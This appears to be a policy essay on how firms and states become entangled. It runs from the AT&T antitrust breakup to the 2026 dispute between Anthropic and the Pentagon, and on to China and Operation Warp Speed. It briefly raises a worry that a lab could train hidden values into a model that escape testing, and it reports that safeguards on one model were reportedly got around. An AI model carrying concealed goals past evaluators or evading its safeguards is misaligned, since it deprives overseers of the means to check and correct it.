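The Justice Department began its second attempt to break up AT&T on 20 November 1974, eighteen years after a settlement let the company keep its manufacturer, Western Electric. According to the department's *Complaint*, AT&T's system served 82 per cent of American telephones and carried more than 90 per cent of interstate calls at least part of the way. The department accused AT&T of obstructing rivals that needed to connect to its network and of buying nearly all its equipment from its own factories. It asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T, and long-distance service from some or all of the local companies.

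Microwave radio had made it possible for small firms such as MCI to offer long-distance lines, and the FCC had begun to license them. The suit arose from their complaints that AT&T would not connect them fairly, not from an accident or scandal.

Legal disputes then stopped the exchange of evidence for more than 30 months. In 1978 Judge Harold Greene made both sides set out their claims in increasing detail, until they had divided the case into 82 episodes. The trial opened in January 1981. The government called close to 100 witnesses and AT&T about 250.

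The Defense Department wanted the antitrust case against AT&T dropped. For decades the company had planned, built, monitored and repaired the network that carried most military messages within the United States, so an officer who lost a circuit knew whom to call. In *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*, Bolling (1983), an Army communications officer, feared losing a single organisation that could guarantee service from one end of a line to the other. The question was pressing because President Reagan wanted "foolproof" communications with the nuclear forces, and the defence plan for 1983–88 included about $18 billion for them.

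In spring 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators that the AT&T network was essential to the country's strategic forces, and his department urged the Justice Department to drop its suit. The same argument had helped the company in 1953. This time the attorney general and his deputy had withdrawn from the case because of earlier connections with the Bell companies, so the decision fell to William Baxter, the head of the antitrust division, who promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". Other officials hoped Congress would settle the matter, and the Justice Department asked for an eleven-month postponement, but Judge Greene refused. In September he rejected AT&T's request to dismiss the case.

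AT&T settled on 8 January 1982, about a month before the trial was due to end, and agreed to give up the local telephone service of its 22 operating companies. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, and the decree cancelled the 1956 restrictions, which had kept it out of the computer business. The local companies had to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms, and could not offer long-distance service or make equipment.

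The two sides tried to present this as only an amendment of the 1956 decree. That would have avoided the Tunney Act of 1974. Under that act, the government must publish such settlements and take comments for sixty days, and a judge must decide whether they serve the public interest. The judge in New Jersey approved the deal after a brief hearing, much as his predecessor had in 1956, then granted the two sides' request to transfer the case to Greene's court. Greene called their reasoning "disingenuous", cancelled the New Jersey approval and applied the Tunney Act's procedures, which drew over 600 comments. He approved the decree in August 1982, after the parties had accepted his changes.

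One provision addressed the military's worry by requiring the local companies to set up a central body as a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. AT&T also had to give the local companies priority support until September 1987. When the break-up took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T's local operations became seven regional companies, and Bellcore, a research organisation they owned jointly, became the point of contact. This replaced only part of what the Pentagon had lost. Officials could call one office about local lines, but long-distance service came from AT&T and its competitors, and no company was responsible for a whole circuit.

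The government took over some of that coordination. In September 1982 Reagan created an advisory committee of telecommunications executives, and in January 1984 a national centre opened where staff from several carriers worked with officials to restore service in emergencies. Bolling expected the armed forces to pay more and need more engineers, because they now had to combine services that AT&T had once provided together.

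It is harder to say how much defence communications suffered. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council warned that the public network was becoming more vulnerable, because companies were concentrating traffic in fewer cables and switches and had little commercial reason to pay for spare ones. But optical fibre and computerised switching would have encouraged this concentration under a single company too. In January 1990 a software fault blocked about half of AT&T's long-distance calls for nine hours, while customers of rival carriers could still get through. Bolling had suggested that competition might eventually improve strategic communications. The break-up has caused no well-known failure of military command since 1984. The Pentagon was right that it would lose a useful service, but it overstated how much it needed a single company to provide it.

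### Did governments wait for a crisis?

Marcuzzi and Terzi claim that a government competing with another state restrains its own champion only after a crisis. Ten ties that have ended provide a test of this claim.

| Company or body | Tie began | First official challenge | Tie ended | Trigger | Tool | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 1600 | 1695, bribery inquiry | 1858 (dissolved 1874) | Near-bankruptcy, 1772; rebellion, 1857 | Successive acts | Civil service, much of the army |
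| Anglo-Persian (BP) | 1914 | 1977, first share sale | 1987 | State's need for money, then policy | Sale of shares | The company |
| RCA and the Navy | 1919 | 1924, trade commission complaint | 1932 | Rivals' complaints about patents | Consent decree | RCA and its radio networks |
| IG Farben | 1933 | 1945, Allied seizure | 1952 | Defeat | Decree and division | BASF, Bayer, Hoechst |
| Zaibatsu | Late 1800s | 1940, plan to curb owners | 1945–48 | Defeat | Dissolved holding companies | Most operating firms |
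| DuPont at Hanford | 1942 | 1944, antitrust suit over other business | 1946 | End of contract | Contract terms | Plant and many staff |
| Telegraph companies | 1945 | 1975, Senate inquiry | 1975 | Press reports and inquiry | Agency closed the programme; 1978 law | Secret cooperation, by 2001 |
| Crypto AG | 1951 | 1994, police questioning | 2018 | CIA's own decision | Sale | Successor firms |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1954 | 1971, court ruling | 1975 | Lost trust; oil embargo | Split by statute | Laboratories, staff |
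| AT&T | 1940s | 1949, antitrust suit | 1984 | Rivals' complaints | Consent decree | Long-distance network, Bell Laboratories |

Four of the ten ties ended shortly after a sudden failure, scandal or war: those of the East India Company, IG Farben, the zaibatsu and the telegraph companies. The AEC is a mixed case because the crisis that moved Congress to act was about oil, not reactors. The other five ended without a crisis, so the claim that such ties end only after one is false as a general rule.

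But most of those five cases are weak evidence against it, because the state had little to lose. General Electric could run Hanford, the Navy no longer needed RCA to keep American radio out of British hands, Britain could buy oil without owning BP, and the CIA chose to give up Crypto AG.

The government broke up AT&T, after two lawsuits over 35 years, even though the Defense Department depended on the company and objected at cabinet level during a tense period of the Cold War. The breakup was easier because AT&T kept the long-distance network, factories and laboratories that mattered most to the Pentagon, and because the company stood to gain from escaping the limits imposed on it in 1956. The outcome also owed a good deal to luck, since a different attorney general might have stopped the case.

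The acts of 1813 and 1833 also count against the claim. Each time, the East India Company's charter was about to expire, so Parliament had to decide by a known date and the company had to argue for keeping its privileges. AT&T's position had no expiry date, but the company faced an antitrust division that bought nothing from it and could sue it.

A crisis does not guarantee thorough reform. The East India Company's near-bankruptcy in 1772 led to an act so weak that Parliament had to replace much of it in 1784. Telephone companies secretly helped the NSA after 2001, even though telegraph companies had been exposed for doing the same in the 1970s.

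After governments split companies up, some of the parts reunited. Mitsubishi's trading company reunited within a decade. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven regional telephone companies, bought what was left of AT&T and took its name. By then mobile and cable companies were competing for the same customers, and the new AT&T never regained the old one's monopoly.

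## How close AI labs and governments are in 2026

The ties between American AI labs and the armed forces are about two years old, whereas most of the ties between firms and states that governments undid in peacetime had lasted for decades. Until January 2024, OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. By early 2026, the Pentagon, now the Department of War, was running AI models on classified networks.

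American labs share secrets and exchange staff with the government, two of the seven kinds of tie listed at the start. None of the labs holds delegated public powers. In June 2026 President Trump raised the idea of public stakes in the leading labs, but it remained an idea that summer.

### What the Pentagon buys

In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (CDAO, 2025). With four suppliers to choose from, the Pentagon seemed to be making an ordinary purchase.

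*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes close cooperation between AI labs and the Pentagon, drawing on more than 400 pages that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The labs agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions, the threats it faced and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would comment on those plans, run simulated crises with officials and forecast the risks of their own future models.

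A lab with such a contract both carries out policy and advises on it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest, because the labs' forecasts so far have emphasised risks that suit them, such as an arms race. Officials who rely on a supplier's forecast may have little to check it against. In 1953 a defense secretary signed a letter that AT&T had largely written. Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, however, requires evidence that a policy moved away from the public interest, and the released pages contain none. The Pentagon asked for the advice, and in its one public quarrel with a lab it rejected what the lab wanted. But the government blacked out its descriptions of later additions to the contracts, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the lack of evidence does little to rule out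 capture.

### Government money as a share of revenue

A company that depends on government orders finds it hard to refuse them. Anthropic's two-year contract was worth at most $25 million a quarter. The company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, so the contract would have brought in at most about 0.15 per cent of that. The US government accounted for 73 per cent of Lockheed Martin's sales in 2024, according to that company's annual report.

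Anthropic's growth explains part of the gap. In the third quarter of 2025, when the contract had just begun, $25 million would have been 1.8 per cent of Anthropic's $1.4 billion revenue. The calculation leaves out sales to other agencies and through contractors and cloud companies, for which there is no public total. Even if these sales were ten times as large as the contract, the government would have supplied less than 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in autumn 2026.

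The government has more power over Anthropic through the company's other customers than through the contract itself. Anthropic estimated that losing all business with federal agencies and defence contractors would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 30 times the contract's yearly value but only about 4 per cent of a year's revenue at the autumn rate, which helps explain how Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon.

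### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding each attack. Anthropic could enforce these limits only through its contracts, because it could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude or alter or switch off a model it had already delivered.

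In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

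The Pentagon had a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, argues that a company may decline government business, but that a critical supplier makes operations uncertain if it keeps control over lawful uses. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials call the company when they needed an exception. He also said one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and Michael did not name anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

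On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

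Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that already relied on it. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Agencies obeyed quickly. The next day, the formally independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

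Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael, who two days earlier had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two laws and two courts

A supply chain designation is meant for suppliers that might sabotage a system or spy through it. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025. Hegseth relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts on 9 March.

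| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts it can reach | War Department's national security systems | Potentially all federal contracts |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | 26 March: designation suspended | 8 April: suspension refused |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

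In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not fit the law and that Hegseth had no authority to impose the wider ban on contractors. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only specific reason was distrust of the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers.

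A week later Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 act was still in force because the appeals court had refused to suspend it in April, during the war with Iran. The court had weighed judicial interference in military procurement against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

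On 25 September the appeals court upheld that designation. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for its view that Claude posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, both judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI, combined with distrust of the supplier, might be enough (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Karen Henderson, who had criticised Hegseth's decision at that hearing, dissented.

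The wording of the laws may explain part of the disagreement, because the older law covers sabotage by "an adversary" and the 2018 act covers sabotage by "any person". The Pentagon also has a reasonable worry that a lab could train its own moral judgements into a new model before delivery, and that testing might not reveal them. But any lab could do this, and the Pentagon was signing new agreements with three others. It also wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months and was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic, which fits badly with a fear of sabotage. Lin's account of the motive therefore seems more convincing. The appeals judges gave more weight to how far a court should second-guess a defence secretary in wartime.

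On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

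### How long Claude took to replace

On 11 September, officials expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), about seven months after Hegseth's order. If Claude had done all of this work in February, no rival had been ready, Anthropic had withdrawn at once, and replacements had then arrived at a steady pace, the Pentagon would have lost about three and a half months' supply. The real loss was smaller because Anthropic had offered to help with the change and kept supplying Claude.

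Those months could still matter in a war. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that, after Hegseth's ban, the US military had used Claude in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. But Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and sue it, and the Pentagon could drop Anthropic, so their interests had not merged.

The Pentagon depends more on the labs as a group than on any one of them, because if all four refused the same use, it would have no similarly capable supplier. OpenAI says that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it punished Anthropic for keeping. Outsiders cannot properly compare the two sets of limits because the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the copy it released. Amodei told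 his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was a competitor and had just lost the business.

xAI is a special case. SpaceX, whose rockets the Pentagon already relies on, bought it in February 2026, so a quarrel over AI models could now endanger satellite launches too.

There is less accountability for what the models do in war than for the contracts, which Anthropic could take to court. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. The company cannot see how the military uses its model, and the military keeps its targeting methods secret. If a strike goes wrong, each could blame the other, and courts and legislators could not easily check who was responsible.

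### Mythos and the National Security Agency

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials were building closer ties with Anthropic. On 7 April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic withheld it from the public and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work. Ten days later Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) began using it around the same time, according to news reports cited in Judge Lin's ruling.

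The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites further reports from early June that the NSA was using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The magazine's view that the aim was to prepare attacks is an inference. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so one arm of the department was apparently adopting the model while the department's leaders told a court that Anthropic could not be trusted.

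It is hard to judge how much the NSA depends on Mythos. Only a few organisations have access to the model, and Anthropic decides which private ones do. The NSA has its own experts and can buy from other labs, but how much better Mythos is than those alternatives is secret. Oversight is better than it was under SHAMROCK because the intelligence committees can now question the agency in private, though outsiders cannot tell whether the committees have asked about Mythos.

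### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

The White House withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May and issued a slightly different one in June. The Cairo Review explains that the order lets a lab give the government access to a new model for 30 days before release. Officials test the model against classified benchmarks and keep the results confidential. The order creates no licence and requires no approval, but several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access, which would make it voluntary mainly in name.

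The order provides only partial accountability. Officials can evaluate a model before its public release, which they could not do a few years ago. But the order itself sets no consequences for a bad result, and secrecy keeps legislators and rival experts from checking whether the officials judged well.

In June the government also restricted a release without a settled procedure. It directed Anthropic to limit access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to The Cairo Review, officials offered no evidence or details, and Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify a broad restriction. The restriction was temporary, and in November Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public.

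Press reports said that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials to the problem. Amazon runs Claude on its servers, is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its own models, so it had reasons both to protect Fable 5 and to see it held back. Nothing public suggests that Amazon acted in bad faith. But the government published neither its evidence nor its legal reasoning, so outsiders could not check whether it was protecting the public or had been misled by a company with a stake in the outcome.

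### National laboratories and shared staff

America's government-owned nuclear weapons laboratories began working with AI companies before the dispute. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for national security research. Sandia, which AT&T once managed, is developing AI to detect threats and support decisions in nuclear command. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for AI work by its laboratories and industry. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

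Both sides gain something hard to find elsewhere. The weapons laboratories get better models, and the AI companies may get data from physical experiments and simulations, which they need because good training data is running short. But the government owns the computers, as it owned the reactors at Hanford, so a company that left could not take the work with it. The agency that runs the laboratories sent Anthropic stop-work orders soon after Trump's directive, which suggests it did not consider any of that work indispensable. CSIS worries more about security, because an intruder who wanted only a company's trade secrets might seem to be spying on nuclear systems.

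People have moved in both directions. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at combat commands, to help personnel use its system. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's product chief and its former head of research. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

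The embedded engineers probably create the most dependence, because they learn how units actually use the models, and a new supplier would have to learn it again. Nakasone's appointment is closer to the hiring that Emery and Faccio studied, but one case cannot show whether it won OpenAI any contracts, and the GAO's counts of former officials predate most of the labs' military work.

### Political spending

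The labs and their leaders also spend money on politics. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main fund supporting Trump. They also backed Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state laws on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI regulation.

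Amodei linked such spending to the Pentagon dispute. In a memo to staff, which the press later published, he suggested that officials disfavoured Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. OpenAI reportedly completed its classified agreement on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the timing looks suspicious. But the Pentagon had been working with all four labs since 2025, and it also made a new agreement with Google. Lin found that the government had retaliated for public criticism and made no finding about donations. There is good evidence of motive and spending, but not that the money changed a security decision. The full spending may never be known, because Public First Action, as a non-profit, does not have to name its donors.

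### How China steers its labs

The Chinese government controls its AI companies more closely but relies on ownership less than outsiders often assume. The Cairo Review lists its tools, which include party channels, cybersecurity reviews, compulsory registration of models, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance. With these tools, officials have little need to take companies over. Government funds also hold golden shares of about 1 per cent in subsidiaries of some large technology firms. The stake in a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, came with a board seat.

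The Chinese government has used its influence against companies' commercial wishes. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, to favour domestic suppliers. A private firm would normally choose its own chips, so this is soft nationalisation in the strict sense. American officials decide which chips may reach China, but they do not tell American labs which to buy.

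The state nevertheless depends on the labs for talent and speed. Beijing wants private firms to lead, and a 2025 law reaffirmed their place in the economy. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the researchers who make the leading labs valuable. A state that orders a company to cooperate still cannot force it to invent a better model. The Nazi regime recognised the same limit when it offered firms contracts instead of seizing them.

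The Chinese army's use of a lab's models is weak evidence of how close the two are. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices and research papers mentioned models from DeepSeek, a private lab. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so the army can run them without the company's help or knowledge. DeepSeek also could not cut off the army's access to models already published.

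A Chinese lab could not realistically do what Anthropic did in March 2026. Chinese law lets companies sue government agencies, but the courts answer to the Communist Party, and China has no independent legislature or press to examine a dispute over military use. Capture is also harder to detect there because company lobbying and official guidance usually happen in private. The reported instruction about Nvidia chips became public only because people familiar with it talked to a foreign newspaper.

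## Whether the lessons of past cases apply to AI labs

American AI labs can still refuse the Pentagon and take it to court, so anyone who predicts that they will end up like AT&T or the East India Company is arguing from history. The argument needs four premises, which people seldom spell out:

1. When companies and states merged interests in the past, the state became dependent, outsiders lost the power to hold either side to account, and the company bent policy its way.
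2. The causes were rivalry between states, few suppliers, secrecy, and companies that knew far more than the officials they dealt with.
3. AI labs and governments share these conditions.
4. Nothing about AI cancels their effects.

Dependence is part of the definition of fusion, so the premise about past harms is really a claim about accountability and policy.

### What a good comparison requires

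Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) for officials who use history to make decisions. They advise separating what is known about a situation from what is unclear and what is presumed, then listing how it resembles the past case and how it differs. One of their examples is the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died of a virus that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford's government set out to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials stopped the programme. No epidemic had come, and some recipients had developed a paralysing nerve disorder.

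In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. Most reasoned from the Korean War, while George Ball, a senior diplomat, cited the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 as a warning. Khong found that leaders tend to choose a past case because it looks similar on the surface, and to keep relying on it when the evidence turns against it. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected more than fifty analogies for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023) and warned that each favours some policies over others.

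Even one company can support different lessons. In *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company*, Ehrlich and Venkat compare the Company with today's technology firms because both claimed to serve knowledge and moved into science and education, which people had seen as the business of states. Most other writers make the comparison because of the Company's army and money.

Writers also tend to choose cases whose outcomes support their arguments. Verity Harding's book *AI Needs You* uses the space race, test-tube babies and the early internet to argue that democracies can steer a new technology. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on international law, calls these curious choices, since Elon Musk now dominates the American space programme and the open internet helped surveillance spread. It suggests limits on weapons of mass destruction and the growth of public utilities as better examples,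 though those cases also turned out fairly well.

To make a useful comparison with AI labs, researchers have to identify what caused the harm in the earlier case, check whether that cause is present now, and include cases chosen without regard to how they ended.

### Dalrymple's East India Company

The historian William Dalrymple argues that the largest technology companies are taking on the attributes of states, and he compares them to the East India Company, which was eventually dismantled. His essay ran in the New York Times in August 2026 and in DT Next as *How the World's Most Powerful Company Was Dismantled*. His best example is Starlink. In 2022 Musk declined to enable the network near Russian-occupied Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Dalrymple likens this to the East India Company's directors deciding in London which Indian rulers to fight, although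 its governors often started wars without asking them.

Dalrymple also describes how a state can harm itself on a company's behalf. In 1773 Parliament let the nearly bankrupt East India Company ship its unsold tea directly to America, where it undercut local merchants, and that December men in Boston threw some of it into the harbour. Dalrymple overstates the law's effect when he writes that it lost Britain thirteen colonies, because colonists had been resisting British taxes since 1765. But the law is a good example of a government legislating to keep a company solvent.

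Some of his figures are weaker. He compares Nvidia's market value of over $5 trillion with Germany's GDP, but market value is the price of an entire company and GDP is one year's output. He says that about 40 per cent of MPs held East India stock, but he earlier put the share at nearly a quarter.

Dalrymple admits that today's companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. This difference is decisive for AI labs, because conquering Bengal made the East India Company so hard to replace. Most of his evidence concerns SpaceX and Palantir, a software company that gets more than 40 per cent of its revenue from the US government. He treats the punishment of Anthropic as proof that the American state is still more powerful than the companies. He also notes that Parliament stepped in to restrain the East India Company's violence in 1773, while the Trump administration tried to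 remove Anthropic's own restraints.

He concludes that states can control corporations if politicians have the nerve. He cites China, which fined Alibaba $2.75 billion after its co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators. The case shows that a state can subdue a large company, but the Chinese officials did not have to answer to an independent court or legislature.

### Operation Warp Speed

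The archives contain more about ties between firms and states that went wrong than about those that went well, so it is fairer to study one whole programme, including both its successes and its failures. Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines, can be studied this way.

The Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed in May 2020. They wanted 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021, according to GAO's *Accelerated COVID-19 Vaccine Development Status and Efforts to Address Manufacturing Challenges* (2021). Officials faced a deadly emergency, and a few companies knew far more about making vaccines than the officials did.

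To spread its risk, the government backed six companies using three kinds of vaccine technology. It also funded a seventh candidate, from Merck and the research organisation IAVI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, but Merck later abandoned it. Companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and in most cases the government carried much of the financial risk. By March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion. The first production orders were for 100 million doses each, according to GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021).

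| Company | Value of order | When the government paid | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery of authorised doses | In use since December |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | As it met milestones | In use since December |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | $1 billion | As it met milestones | Authorised in February |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | As it met milestones | Trial results announced |
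| Novavax | $1.6 billion | As it met milestones | British trial results announced |
| Sanofi, with GlaxoSmithKline | $1.8 billion | As it met milestones | Second of three trial phases |

The government fixed prices in advance, at $19.50 a dose for Pfizer and $12.25 for Moderna, plus another $3 a dose if Moderna won authorisation by the end of January. It had the option to buy 400 million more doses from Moderna at $16.50 each. It could also end the contracts, though it would usually owe money for work already done.

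The first Americans received a Covid-19 vaccine on 14 December 2020, after a shorter development period than for any earlier vaccine. Trials of the first two vaccines showed about 95 per cent efficacy. Production was slower than officials had hoped, and companies had released only 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021. But GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) records that the government had acquired more than 673 million doses by September 2021, enough for 373 million people.

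The partnership also ended on time. Its memorandum expired unless the two departments renewed it, and in April 2021 they agreed to dissolve the partnership by 31 December. They did so, although GAO found that the health department had not worked out how to replace the skills the military had supplied.

Some of the protection was weak. The companies kept most of their intellectual property. The five companies other than Pfizer agreed to license their vaccines to another manufacturer if they stopped production or went bankrupt, but the clause did not cover production faults or price rises. Officials expected competition to hold prices down, but in June 2022 the government agreed to pay Pfizer $3.2 billion for another 105 million doses, or about $30 each, more than 50% above the 2020 price.

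The programme's chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, was a former GlaxoSmithKline executive. WSHU (2020) reported that the government hired him as a consultant, so he did not have to follow the disclosure and divestment process for federal employees. Senator Warren's office (2020) complained that he still held about $10 million of GlaxoSmithKline stock while the company shared in the Sanofi order. Slaoui replied that he held himself to the highest ethical standards. He had a financial motive, but no public evidence shows that he steered money to the company, so the case falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

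The worst failure was at the Baltimore plant where Emergent BioSolutions, already the government's only supplier of licensed anthrax vaccine, made bulk vaccine for both Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. According to the House Oversight Committee's *Committees' Report on Emergent BioSolutions Uncovers Extensive Vaccine Manufacturing Failures* (2022), just before an inspection in February 2021, employees removed labels that marked suspect batches, "to avoid drawing attention". The following month the plant cross-contaminated the two vaccines. The government ended the contract that November, after paying $330 million.

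By August 2022 the losses had reached more than 525 million doses, according to *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. Inspectors had warned about the plant in April 2020, a month before Emergent won a $628 million contract, but Robert Kadlec, a senior health official at the time, said nobody had told him. Democrats led both committees and were criticising a Republican administration's contract, but inspection reports and the company's emails support the main findings.

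Emergent's failure fits the premise about causes well. Two companies that looked like independent suppliers relied on a single factory, whose staff hid problems from inspectors. The vaccination programme survived because Pfizer made its own doses and Moderna used other contractors.

Warp Speed came close for a while to merging the interests of firms and the state, by the definition used for every other case. A defender of the argument from history could reply that it never merged anyone's interests, but counting only the ties that went badly would make the argument's premise true by definition. For eleven weeks Pfizer and Moderna supplied every authorised dose, and Moderna needed the government's money. Several suppliers, fixed purchases and an expiry date then let both sides end the arrangement, as DuPont's contract had done at Hanford. In the same pandemic the British government bought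 protective equipment without competitive tenders, and people with political connections quickly won contracts.

The historical cases therefore support only a weaker version of the premise about past harms. Merged interests have often damaged accountability, most clearly in the cases of the telegraph companies and Crypto AG. Policy capture is much harder to prove, and the best example is AT&T's influence on the Defense Department. Warp Speed was also easier to evaluate than military AI, because a regulator could judge the vaccines from large trials with public results. Outsiders can seldom find out how well a model chooses targets.

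### How far AI labs share the conditions

Three of the four conditions clearly hold. The United States and China each treat AI as a contest with the other. Much of what the labs do for the military is classified. Expertise is also concentrated in companies, since they released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2022, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*.

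It is less clear that governments have too few suppliers. The Pentagon had agreements with four labs, and expected to need only about seven months to replace Claude in classified work. But the Emergent case is a reason to look at what the labs have in common. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all the advanced chips they use, whichever company designs them. Losing its factories would not stop the models already running, but it would delay every lab's next model.

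AI labs can depend on governments even though government orders are a tiny part of their income, less than 2 per cent in Anthropic's case. A company can need a government for things other than money. The East India Company made its money from trade but could not trade without its charter, and AI labs need electricity, chips and permission to sell abroad.

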